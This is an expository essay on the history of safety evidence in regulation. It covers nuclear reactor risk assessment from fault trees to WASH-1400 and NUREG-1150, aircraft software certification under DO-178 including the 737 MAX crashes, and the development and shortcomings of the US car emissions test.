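A *fault tree* works backward from a failure to the component failures that could cause it. Bell Labs developed the technique in 1962 for the US missile program. For example, a reactor's emergency cooling might need one valve to open and at least one of two pumps to start. Cooling then fails if the valve sticks *or* if pump A *and* pump B fail. Suppose the valve sticks once in 10,000 attempts and each pump fails once in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts.

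Now suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that also disables the other pump, such as a technician making the same maintenance mistake on both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Each pump still fails once in 100 attempts, but that 0.01 now consists of a 0.001 chance that a shared cause disables both pumps and a 0.009 chance that the pump fails separately. The chance of losing both is therefore 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009), or about 0.00108.

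An *event tree* works forward from an initial mishap through the safety systems that then work or fail. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, multiplying that rate by the chance that cooling fails gives the frequency of a break without cooling:

| | Independent pumps | Pumps with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| Cooling fails (either of the above) | 0.0002 | 0.00118 |
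| Pipe break without cooling | once in 5 million years | once in about 850,000 years |

The shared cause makes the accident about six times as likely, although neither pump has become less reliable. Adding a third pump does not help much. Three independent pumps would fail together once in a million attempts, but if the shared cause disables all three, they still fail together about once in a thousand.

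A dispute over emergency shutdown systems showed how large this error could be. These systems push control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that they failed about once in a thousand attempts, partly because a common cause could disable several components at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. GE put the odds of an accident in which shutdown failed at less than one in 400 trillion, which the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer called "nonsense". Wellock reports that American, Canadian and British experts put the odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

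The AEC's staff responded with an informal target of a one-in-ten-million chance for any single accident scenario. Nobody could confirm from experience that a plant met this target, and the same problem affects aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours.

### WASH-1400

Until 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission could argue that the containment building would hold whatever happened to the core. That year, reviewers of two large new reactors realized that a melted core might breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that the industry then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable. That argument depended on a probability that nobody had managed to calculate.

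Outsiders also pressed the AEC for estimates of accident risk. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1971 a federal court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving out the worst accidents. The AEC excluded them because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million.

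In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to plan the study that became WASH-1400. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen warned him that the results would lack precision. Over the next three years, more than 50 people built fault trees and event trees for two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The study was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment*, an analysis that identifies the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and estimates the frequency and consequences of each.

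The results surprised even Rasmussen. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, he had given the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The draft published in August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at one in 17,000, though it found that the consequences would usually be limited. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several components at once. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, after which the pressure drops and low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small leak the pressure stays high, so operators need high-pressure pumps to force water in.

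By the time the final report appeared in October 1975, Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most readers saw only the executive summary, which stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, leaving out later cancer deaths. The summary also compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with very uncertain ones.

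### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After Representative Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not tell whether the report's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain its error bands were too narrow but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also pointed out that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, so its results are always open to revision.

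The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. The industry's defenders partly agreed with the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found that the study's average estimate of risk was about twelve times too high, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of thirteen.

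On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings. In a policy statement that Chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and called the overall risk figure unreliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the estimates to compare designs, for example, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Newspapers reported the decision as a repudiation, and many of the staff seem to have seen it that way. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

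Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation reached the public.

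The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, and WASH-1400 had named both as major sources of risk. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had criticized the NRC for giving these too little attention in its research and regulation. But WASH-1400 had not predicted the sequence of events, in which operators turned off the pumps. It had not analyzed that type of reactor either, because the one it studied at Surry had a different design. One accident also could not confirm a probability of one in 17,000. American power reactors had run for only some hundreds of reactor-years by then, so a partial meltdown that early was, if anything, a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

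The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of dangers but not its overall risk estimate, which remained as uncertain as it had been in January. Support for the ranking was enough to restore the method's reputation. A presidential commission and the NRC's own special inquiry both recommended more use of risk assessment, and the inquiry criticized the NRC for being slow to adopt it. The accident also made the old approach of analyzing design-basis accidents look worse, because the NRC had used it to license the reactor.

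### From recommendation to routine use

Analysts could now check parts of the method against experience. A 1982 study for the NRC, described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, screened 19,400 reports of reactor events from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 that had significantly raised the risk of core damage. The overall estimates still could not be validated directly. A 1984 NRC review explained that accidents expected about once in 10,000 reactor-years were too rare to provide enough data. It put the uncertainty at roughly a factor of ten for failures that began inside the plant and a factor of ten to thirty for fires, floods and earthquakes.

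In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses, preferably with a risk assessment. It was also updating WASH-1400 with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. The NRC published a draft of the study in 1987, substantially changed both the analysis and the report after comments, and submitted a second draft to two peer reviews. The final version of December 1990 estimated the chance of a core melt at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant per year. Lewis and colleagues had found the peer review of WASH-1400 inadequate. The NRC fixed this for NUREG-1150, and it had more than fifteen years of new data.

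Even then, the agency had no general policy on when its staff should rely on such estimates, and its safety advisers raised concerns about this in 1991. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) committed the agency to using risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and techniques allowed, alongside the older rules. One commenter on the draft objected that people were already using risk assessments without consistent standards. The NRC conceded that the plants' own studies were not yet a complete basis for regulatory decisions.

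The concern was well founded. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the NRC, cites two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The first calculations put the probability of an accident at one plant about thirteen times as high as at the other, and recalculation reduced the ratio to two.

Two guides addressed the gap. Regulatory Guide 1.174, from 1998, described how plant owners could use risk estimates to support a request to change their license terms. Regulatory Guide 1.200, from 2004, explained how to judge whether an assessment was technically good enough for such uses.

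### The length of the lag

| End point | Year | Years from the 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Siting criteria | 1962 | 8 |
| General Design Criteria | 1971 | 17 |
| Emergency-cooling rule | 1974 | 20 |
| WASH-1400, the first full risk assessment | 1975 | 21 |
| NUREG-1150 | 1990 | 36 |
| Policy statement on risk assessment | 1995 | 41 |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | 1998 | 44 |
| Regulatory Guide 1.200 | 2004 | 50 |

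For estimates of accident risk, the best date for an accepted standard is probably 1998, because that year's guide set out what companies should submit. The 1995 statement only announced a policy. If a standard must also define which assessments are good enough, 2004 is the better date. Either way, the lag is more than four decades.

But Congress had asked for "adequate protection", which does not obviously require a probability, and the AEC had a detailed standard for showing such protection much earlier. It published its final General Design Criteria in February 1971, after drafts in 1965 and 1967. They required, among other things, that vital safety systems still work if any single component fails. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling might not work as designed. The AEC opened contentious hearings in January 1972 and issued a rule on emergency cooling in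 January 1974. The rule required applicants to calculate what would happen after a pipe break, using an acceptable model, and show that the metal around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F.

These rules specified which analysis applicants had to submit and what result was sufficient. The regulator applied them routinely, and companies designed plants to meet them. By the definition used for drugs, they were an accepted standard, and the lag was about twenty years. The siting criteria were a written standard after only eight years.

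The right figure depends on what the evidence was supposed to show. Meeting the early rules showed that a plant could withstand the accidents on a list, but it could not show that a serious accident was unlikely, because that also depends on accidents missing from the list and on how often safety systems fail together. The AEC and the industry told the public that serious accidents were very improbable, and accepted evidence for that claim took about twice as long.

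The Act did little to produce that evidence. Companies could get licenses under the interim rules, so they did not need a risk estimate to sell a reactor, although GE and others came to favor estimating risk in the late 1960s. Fault trees came from the missile program. Pressure for a full study came largely from critics, environmental law and the AEC's wish to reassure the public, and the NRC overcame its caution about the results only after an accident. Yet the interim rules made the later estimates possible, because they let reactors operate, and much of the failure data that GE had lacked in 1953 could come only from operating reactors.

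## Aircraft software: a standard for how code is made, because its failure rate could not be measured

Nuclear regulators took about four decades to accept estimates of how often a reactor might have a serious accident. Aviation regulators settled on a numerical limit for catastrophic failures sooner. Engineers could show that hardware met the limit but not that software did, because nobody could measure a software failure rate that low. In 1982 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, instead accepted a standard for how companies write and check their code, and manufacturers still use its successors.

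### A general rule meets software

Companies had to prove that aircraft software was safe under section 25.1309 of the FAA's regulations, which covers all kinds of equipment and systems on large airplanes. No law required this specifically for software. According to the FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), an advisory circular, the agency had for years mainly considered one fault at a time when it evaluated systems. It revised the rule in 1970 because airplane systems had become more complex and more critical, and companies then had to consider combinations of faults too. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which amended the rule again, dates the revised criteria to a notice of 8 April 1970.

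The 1970 revision also introduced the rule that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it had to be. A failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" had to be "extremely improbable". For companies that calculated probabilities, the 1982 circular set this at about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

Software reached airplanes in the 1970s. In *Software Specs*, Watrous (2005) recalled that by the end of that decade regulators needed guidance on software that industry would accept. Watrous was president of RTCA, the nonprofit that wrote the guidance. The FAA's circular listed primary flight controls, automatic landing systems and displays of altitude and airspeed among the functions an airplane might need for safe flight. A computer that took over one of these functions had to meet the same limit as the equipment it replaced.

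### Where one in a billion came from

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains the limit with an imaginary fleet of 100 airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Each airplane has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways.

flight hours in the life of the fleet = 100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷

catastrophic failure conditions = 10 × 10 = 100

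permitted rate for each condition = 1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

At this rate, each condition has about a 1% chance of occurring during the life of the fleet. If all 100 conditions had this rate, the fleet would suffer one catastrophe on average, and would more likely than not suffer at least one.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current version of the circular, traces the number to British rules for the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that airplane systems caused 10% of them. They therefore allowed one severe accident per ten million hours from all system failures. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours.

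The British regulators started from the accident rate of the time, while Rushby's calculation for a fleet starts from the aim of no catastrophe at all. Both rely on a round guess of 100 conditions. Rushby adds that manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and that each airplane flies more hours, but regulators have kept the same limit. The FAA treats it as an aid to judgment. It may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, and it can reject a calculation that meets the limit if experience shows that the failure happens.

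### Why testing could not reach it

Hardware engineers use fault trees, as reactor engineers do, to show that their designs meet such low limits. The 1982 circular referred companies to the nuclear regulator's handbook on the method. Backup parts lower the calculated failure rate as long as they fail independently.

Backup copies of a program fail together, because they all make the same error when given the same inputs. Code fails when a flight produces a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often such situations arise, and the programmers don't know which situations those are.

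Engineers could instead run the software and count failures. If it fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, the test must be so long that software exactly at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

e^(−t/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so *t* ≈ 3 billion hours

One test rig running day and night would need about 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours, and 1,000 rigs would need about 340. In service, 1,000 airplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years, and nobody could change the software in the meantime.

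Two papers published in 1993 examined whether another method could avoid this problem. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that none of the statistical methods then available could. One method extrapolates from how quickly testers find and fix bugs, but at such low failure rates it also needs impossibly long tests. Another has separate teams write versions of the same program and takes a vote among their outputs. The calculated benefit assumes that the versions fail independently, but experiments had shown that they fail together more often than this assumption predicts. Measuring how often they fail together would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

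Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program and sees it run for a year without failing should give it roughly even odds of running for another year without failing. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours, they would need to have already seen about a billion hours without a failure. Anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a billion hours after a few thousand hours of testing is therefore relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini did not think that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could justify so strong a belief.

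In a 1982 circular, the FAA acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had found "valid quantitative methods" for estimating the probability of errors in a system's specification or design. The agency was especially concerned about errors in computer programs.

### What DO-178 requires

In the same paragraph, the FAA accepted an RTCA document called DO-178 and told companies to follow it for software in important functions. Committees of manufacturers, regulators and other interested parties write RTCA's standards in public meetings. They revised DO-178 in 1985 as DO-178A and in 1992 as DO-178B, which the FAA then formally recognized.

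DO-178B sets objectives and leaves the methods to the company. The number of objectives depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
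| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 28 |
| E | None | No limit | None |

The rates come from the FAA's guidance and apply to failures of airplane functions. DO-178B requires companies to write plans, state what the software must do, review the design and the code, run tests and control every version. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking. The standard does not require companies to show that their code meets the FAA's rates.

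Much of this work is tracing requirements through to code and tests. A designer might begin with the requirement that the fuel system keep the engines supplied. The software requirements then state when the program must open a valve between two tanks, and more detailed ones give the exact fuel levels. Engineers record which lines of code carry out each requirement and which tests check it, so they can find any requirement that lacks a test and any code that lacks a requirement. Such code is a particular worry because it might do something in flight that nobody intended.

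Level A has one objective that Level B lacks, a measure of testing called *modified condition/decision coverage*. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, the panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the throttle is at idle:

| Test | Wheels on ground | Throttle at idle | Correct result |
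|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Raise spoilers |
| 2 | Yes | No | Keep them down |
| 3 | No | Yes | Keep them down |
| 4 | No | No | Keep them down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the throttle, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the wheels. The result changes each time, so tests 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the criterion. Tests 1 and 4 would satisfy a weaker criterion, which only requires the decision to come out both ways. But if the programmer had typed *or* instead of *and*, the program would still pass those two tests, and the spoilers would rise in flight whenever the pilots idled the engines. The program would fail test 3. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but as few as 11 tests can satisfy the stronger criterion.

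Engineers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. Rushby points out that this also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because tests based on less detailed ones would miss some of its branches, and that it exposes code no test can reach. If the written requirement had left out the throttle, for instance, no test based on it would have deliberately varied the throttle, and the measurement would probably have revealed the omission. But if both the requirement and the code leave out a necessary condition, the tests can achieve full coverage without revealing the omission.

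### Four years, fourteen, or still waiting

The lag for aircraft software is best counted from when software made the 1970 rule hard to apply. An encyclopedia article on the FAA's circular, *AC 25.1309-1*, cites Leslie Johnson of Boeing for the point that certification work in the late 1970s exposed the failure of statistical methods for software. Taking 1978 as a rough date gives these intervals:

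| End point | Year | Years from the 1970 rule | Years from about 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178, accepted by the FAA | 1982 | 12 | 4 |
| DO-178A | 1985 | 15 | 7 |
| DO-178B | 1992 | 22 | 14 |
| DO-178C completed | 2011 | 41 | 33 |
| DO-178C recognized by the FAA | 2013 | 43 | 35 |

The first written standard took about four years. It was arguably also the first accepted standard, since the FAA told companies to use it straight away. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) still lets companies reuse some code approved under that 1982 document if it has a good service history. But RTCA replaced the document after three years and its successor after seven. The next version, DO-178B, remained current for nearly two decades, and companies with established DO-178B processes may keep using them under certain conditions. Fourteen years,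 the time it took to reach DO-178B, is therefore the safer estimate for a settled standard.

Updating the standard was slow even after everyone had agreed on the basic approach. The committee for DO-178C first met in March 2005, and Watrous expected it to finish in 2008. It finished in December 2011, and the FAA recognized the new standard in July 2013. According to Rushby, DO-178C is mostly a set of supplements that extend DO-178B to newer ways of writing and checking software, including mathematical proof. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for verifying aircraft software, reported in June 2026 that nobody was planning another major revision.

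All these dates are for a standard on how companies make software. There is still no accepted way to prove that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, nearly fifty years after regulators began to need one. The FAA got a standard quickly because it accepted evidence about how the software was made instead. In that sense, DO-178 began as an interim rule and became permanent.

### Why more checking should mean fewer failures

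The permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, yet Level A adds only one objective, along with more independent checking. All the objectives concern whether the code is correct, and the standard does not explain how extra evidence of correctness would produce a lower failure rate. Rushby writes that this question has received little attention.

His answer uses an idea that he credits to Littlewood, Strigini and another researcher. A program is *perfect*, in their sense, if it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is more demanding than correctness, because a correct program only has to meet its written requirements, while a perfect one has to do what the requirements should have said. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an engineer can give a probability that it is, and extra checking can reasonably raise that probability.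 Since a perfect program never fails, the chance of failure has a simple upper limit:

P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Nuclear and aviation regulators have used this product in opposite ways. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, which sets the first term to 1. They require enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. By the same arithmetic as before, that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. If they accepted that good development work reduced the chance of imperfection to one in ten, about 300 demands would be enough. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, which sets the second term to 1. The development process then has to make the chance of imperfection as low as one in a billion.

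Rushby doubts that any process achieves this. From the incidents on record, he estimates that recent aircraft software fails about once in ten million hours, or more often. He also thinks that the enormous amount of testing on complete systems and airplanes, for which companies take no formal credit, plausibly keeps the second term below one in 1,000. Level A would then need to provide only about a one-in-10,000 chance of imperfection:

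10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

This account of what the standard does is more believable, and it gives the testing a role. But it also implies a failure rate a hundred times worse than the target. Rushby calls the argument a sketch because it skips over the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. Its main number is also a matter of judgment, and confirming it directly would take about 30,000 Level A programs, all known to be perfect.

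### The record up to 2011

When Rushby wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Half of all aviation deaths used to come from accidents in which pilots lost track of their position and flew into the ground or a mountain, and computerized warning systems had largely ended such accidents.

One software-related close call had caused serious injuries, and several others were less severe. In one of these, false signals about the thrust reversers, which slow an airplane after landing, made the panels on the front of the wings retract during takeoff. Essentially all of the software failures that Rushby knew of came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. We would expect this if DO-178B works well for what it checks, because it requires thorough testing of code against its requirements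 but does less to catch errors in the requirements themselves.

Aircraft software's good record is limited evidence for the standard, because any of several other factors could explain much of it. Airlines and regulators investigate every accident and learn from it, new airplanes resemble old ones, and a few experienced companies build most of the systems. Outsiders cannot separate these effects because companies don't publish their internal data. Rushby concluded that the approach seemed to work but that nobody knew exactly how well, or why.

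Rushby also worried that some of these other protections were weakening as companies sent more software work to suppliers with less safety experience. The FAA relied on the manufacturers' own engineers to do much of its checking. Rushby thought this had advantages, because they knew the systems better than outsiders could, but he noted that it could look like a conflict of interest.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

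In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. The model had been in commercial service for less than two years.

In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the airplane's nose down. Boeing had added it to make the airplane handle more like earlier 737s when the nose was high. MCAS relied on only one of the airplane's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS responded as its designers had specified. The main software fault was in the requirements, which let one bad sensor trigger the system repeatedly. The investigations did not find that a coding error in MCAS caused either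 crash.

Those requirements followed from Boeing's safety assessment. Under rule 25.1309, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement MCAS would cause but had not simulated the sensor failure behind it. In the real flights, that failure also set off several warnings, which made the situation much harder to understand.

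A smaller fault did involve software that failed to meet its requirements. The airplane should have displayed an alert when its two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on airplanes with an optional extra indicator. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because it might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. The display software, which handled less critical functions, had entered service with the kind of defect DO-178 is meant to catch.

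Whether the crashes end the clean record depends on how "software error" is defined. If it means code that departs from its requirements, MCAS did not have one. By Rushby's criterion of perfection, MCAS failed twice, because the passengers' safety depended on perfection and the software standard could only provide evidence of correctness. Rushby had identified this problem seven years before the first crash.

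Boeing's repair changed what MCAS was supposed to do. The new version compares both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. Regulators corrected the guidance on safety assessments and left DO-178C in place. The 1982 circular had let companies treat a failure as prevented if a properly trained crew could be expected to deal with it. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make companies document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA did so in its 2024 circular. Companies that rely on pilots to respond should now verify that the crew will recognize the warning and can act in time. The FAA still does not think anyone can calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake.

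## Car emissions: a test available at once, and decades before it matched real driving

Aviation regulators judged how companies made software because nobody could measure how rarely it failed. Car exhaust is much easier to measure. The United States passed a strict emissions law at the end of 1970 and had a test for it within six months. But the test covered only gentle city driving. American regulators did not add faster and harder driving until 1996, and cars in Europe did not have to pass a test on real roads until 2017.

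### A limit that cars could not yet meet

Congress first authorized federal limits on car emissions in 1965, but the limits could be only as strict as existing technology allowed. The federal judge Leventhal (1973) described progress as halting in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

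On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that cars of the 1975 model year emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. The amendments, which supporters called "drastic medicine", were an example of *technology forcing*, in which a legislature sets a limit that existing products cannot meet and relies on the threat of lost sales to make companies develop better ones.

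The threat was hard to believe, because about one American job in seven depended on making cars. Congress therefore added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could delay the limits by one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them and the technology was still not available.

Several carmakers applied for the delay in 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused. Carmakers and their suppliers had run about 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to keep meeting them. The EPA relied on a prediction instead:

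emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied their emissions at 4,000 miles by an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles and the Academy's would give 0.75. The limit was 0.41. The EPA assumed that owners would replace one part of the system along the way, but Leventhal found that it had never explained why there should be no deterioration.

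In February 1973 the court told the EPA to reconsider its refusal to delay the limits by a year. The court thought a delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. It thought wrongly refusing the delay could do much more damage, because the government would never shut down the car industry and would probably relax the limits at the last minute, and the company that had done most to comply would suffer. An EPA official had argued the opposite, because the agency could correct a wrong refusal later but probably not a wrong delay.

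Ruckelshaus granted the extra year that April. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his reasons. He feared that production would break down if companies put catalytic converters on every car at once. A converter is a canister in the exhaust system, coated with metals such as platinum, that turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. He set interim limits that he expected to require converters on all new cars in California, about a tenth of the national market, so that every company would learn to build them.

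The plan worked, and a White House (1975) paper describes the converter as the device carmakers used to meet the limits for 1975 and 1976 models. But delays continued, and an article from *Science*, reprinted in the Congressional Record, reported in March 1975 that companies wanted another year for their 1977 models. President Ford then proposed keeping the existing limits through the 1981 model year, according to a White House statement. Congress also postponed the original limits, which took effect with 1980 models for hydrocarbons and 1981 models for carbon monoxide. Technology forcing therefore produced the technology five or six years late.

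### How the test worked

On 23 June 1971, the EPA published limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, together with the procedure for measuring them. The later dispute in court was mainly about whether cars could meet these limits in 1975.

It could act so quickly because officials had been testing exhaust for years. *Evolution of Federal Light-Duty Mass Emission Regulations* (1973) describes an earlier federal test, used for 1970 models, that took cars through seven driving modes. Engineers ran 30 cars without emission controls through both that test and its 1972 replacement to work out how to convert results between them.

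The new test's driving pattern came from Los Angeles. *Laboratory Simulation of Driving Conditions in the Los Angeles Area* (Hass, Sweeney and Pattison, 1966) described a street route chosen to represent morning commutes. The EPA's *Final Technical Report on Aggressive Driving Behavior* (1995) explains how the route became a test. Employees of California's vehicle pollution laboratory had recorded their trips to work in a 1964 Chevrolet, then searched for a route near the laboratory that put similar demands on the engine. Around 1970, six EPA drivers each drove this 12-mile route. Engineers discarded one recording because it differed from the others, then chose the one closest to the average time from the remaining five.

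They then shortened the recording to match an average Los Angeles trip and reduced any acceleration above 3.3 miles per hour per second, the most that laboratory rollers of the time could handle. The resulting trip covered 7.46 miles in 1,372 seconds, at an average of 19.6 miles per hour (Kruse and Huls, 1973, *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule*).

From the 1975 model year, the test had these steps:

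1. Technicians leave the car parked for 12 to 36 hours so that the engine is cold.
2. They place its driven wheels on rollers that imitate the car's weight and the resistance of the air and road. The laboratory is between 68°F and 86°F.
3. A driver starts the engine and follows the *speed trace*, a line that gives the required speed at every second.
4. Equipment mixes the exhaust with air and collects samples in bags.
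5. The driver switches off the engine, waits ten minutes, restarts it and repeats the first 505 seconds of the trace.
6. Technicians measure the concentration of each pollutant in the bags and use it to calculate grams per mile.

The restart let the EPA estimate emissions for a trip that began with a warm engine as well as one that began cold. The final result was a weighted average:

result = 0.43 × cold-start trip + 0.57 × warm-start trip

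For example, a car that emitted 0.6 grams of hydrocarbons per mile on the cold trip and 0.2 on the warm one would score 0.37 and pass. Most of the emissions came from the first few minutes, before the converter was hot enough to work.

### What the test missed

In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to review the test within 18 months and revise it as necessary to reflect "actual current driving conditions". The EPA soon found that it had little data on how Americans drove. Its *Federal Test Procedure Review Project* (1993) reported that the only relevant American survey with second-by-second speeds dated from 1983. That survey covered 47 drivers in Columbus, Ohio, who used three loaned cars.

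In 1992 the EPA, carmakers and California's air regulator surveyed driving in four cities. They fitted recorders to almost 400 private cars in Baltimore, Spokane and Atlanta. Patrol cars with laser rangefinders also tracked other drivers in Baltimore, Spokane and Los Angeles. Nearly 13% of driving time in the three cities with recorders involved combinations of speed and acceleration that the emissions test did not include.

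Separate experiments measured how much the missing conditions mattered. The EPA's *Proposed Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1995) brought the results together:

| | In the test | In real use | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | At most 57 mph | Above 60 mph for 7% of driving time | More nitrogen oxides, from hotter combustion |
| Hard acceleration | At most 3.3 mph per second | Sometimes above 15 mph per second | About ten times the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in one hard acceleration |
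| Air conditioning | Switched off, with slightly more resistance from the rollers | On 77% of the time on hot days in Phoenix | More nitrogen oxides, mostly while idling or accelerating |
| Restarts | After 10 minutes or at least 12 hours | Nearly 40% of stops in Baltimore lasted from 10 minutes to 2 hours | Seven times the hydrocarbons after an hour's stop as after 10 minutes |

Restarts mattered because a converter cools much faster than an engine. After an hour's stop, the engine is still warm but the converter is almost cold. The test's weights implied that 57% of trips began with a hot converter, but in Baltimore only about 30% did. If the other 70% had all polluted as much as a fully cold start, the car in the earlier example would have averaged 0.48 grams per mile, above the limit. That is an upper estimate, because a warm engine lowers emissions.

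Hard acceleration raised emissions because companies had programmed most cars to add extra fuel under heavy load. The extra fuel gave more power and kept the engine and converter from overheating, but a converter works best when the engine gets exactly enough air to burn its fuel. In one hard acceleration, eight cars emitted an average of 22 grams of carbon monoxide per second. After their manufacturers reprogrammed them not to add the fuel, they emitted about 2 grams per second. According to the EPA in 1993, the recording that engineers had discarded around 1970 contained much harder acceleration than the others.

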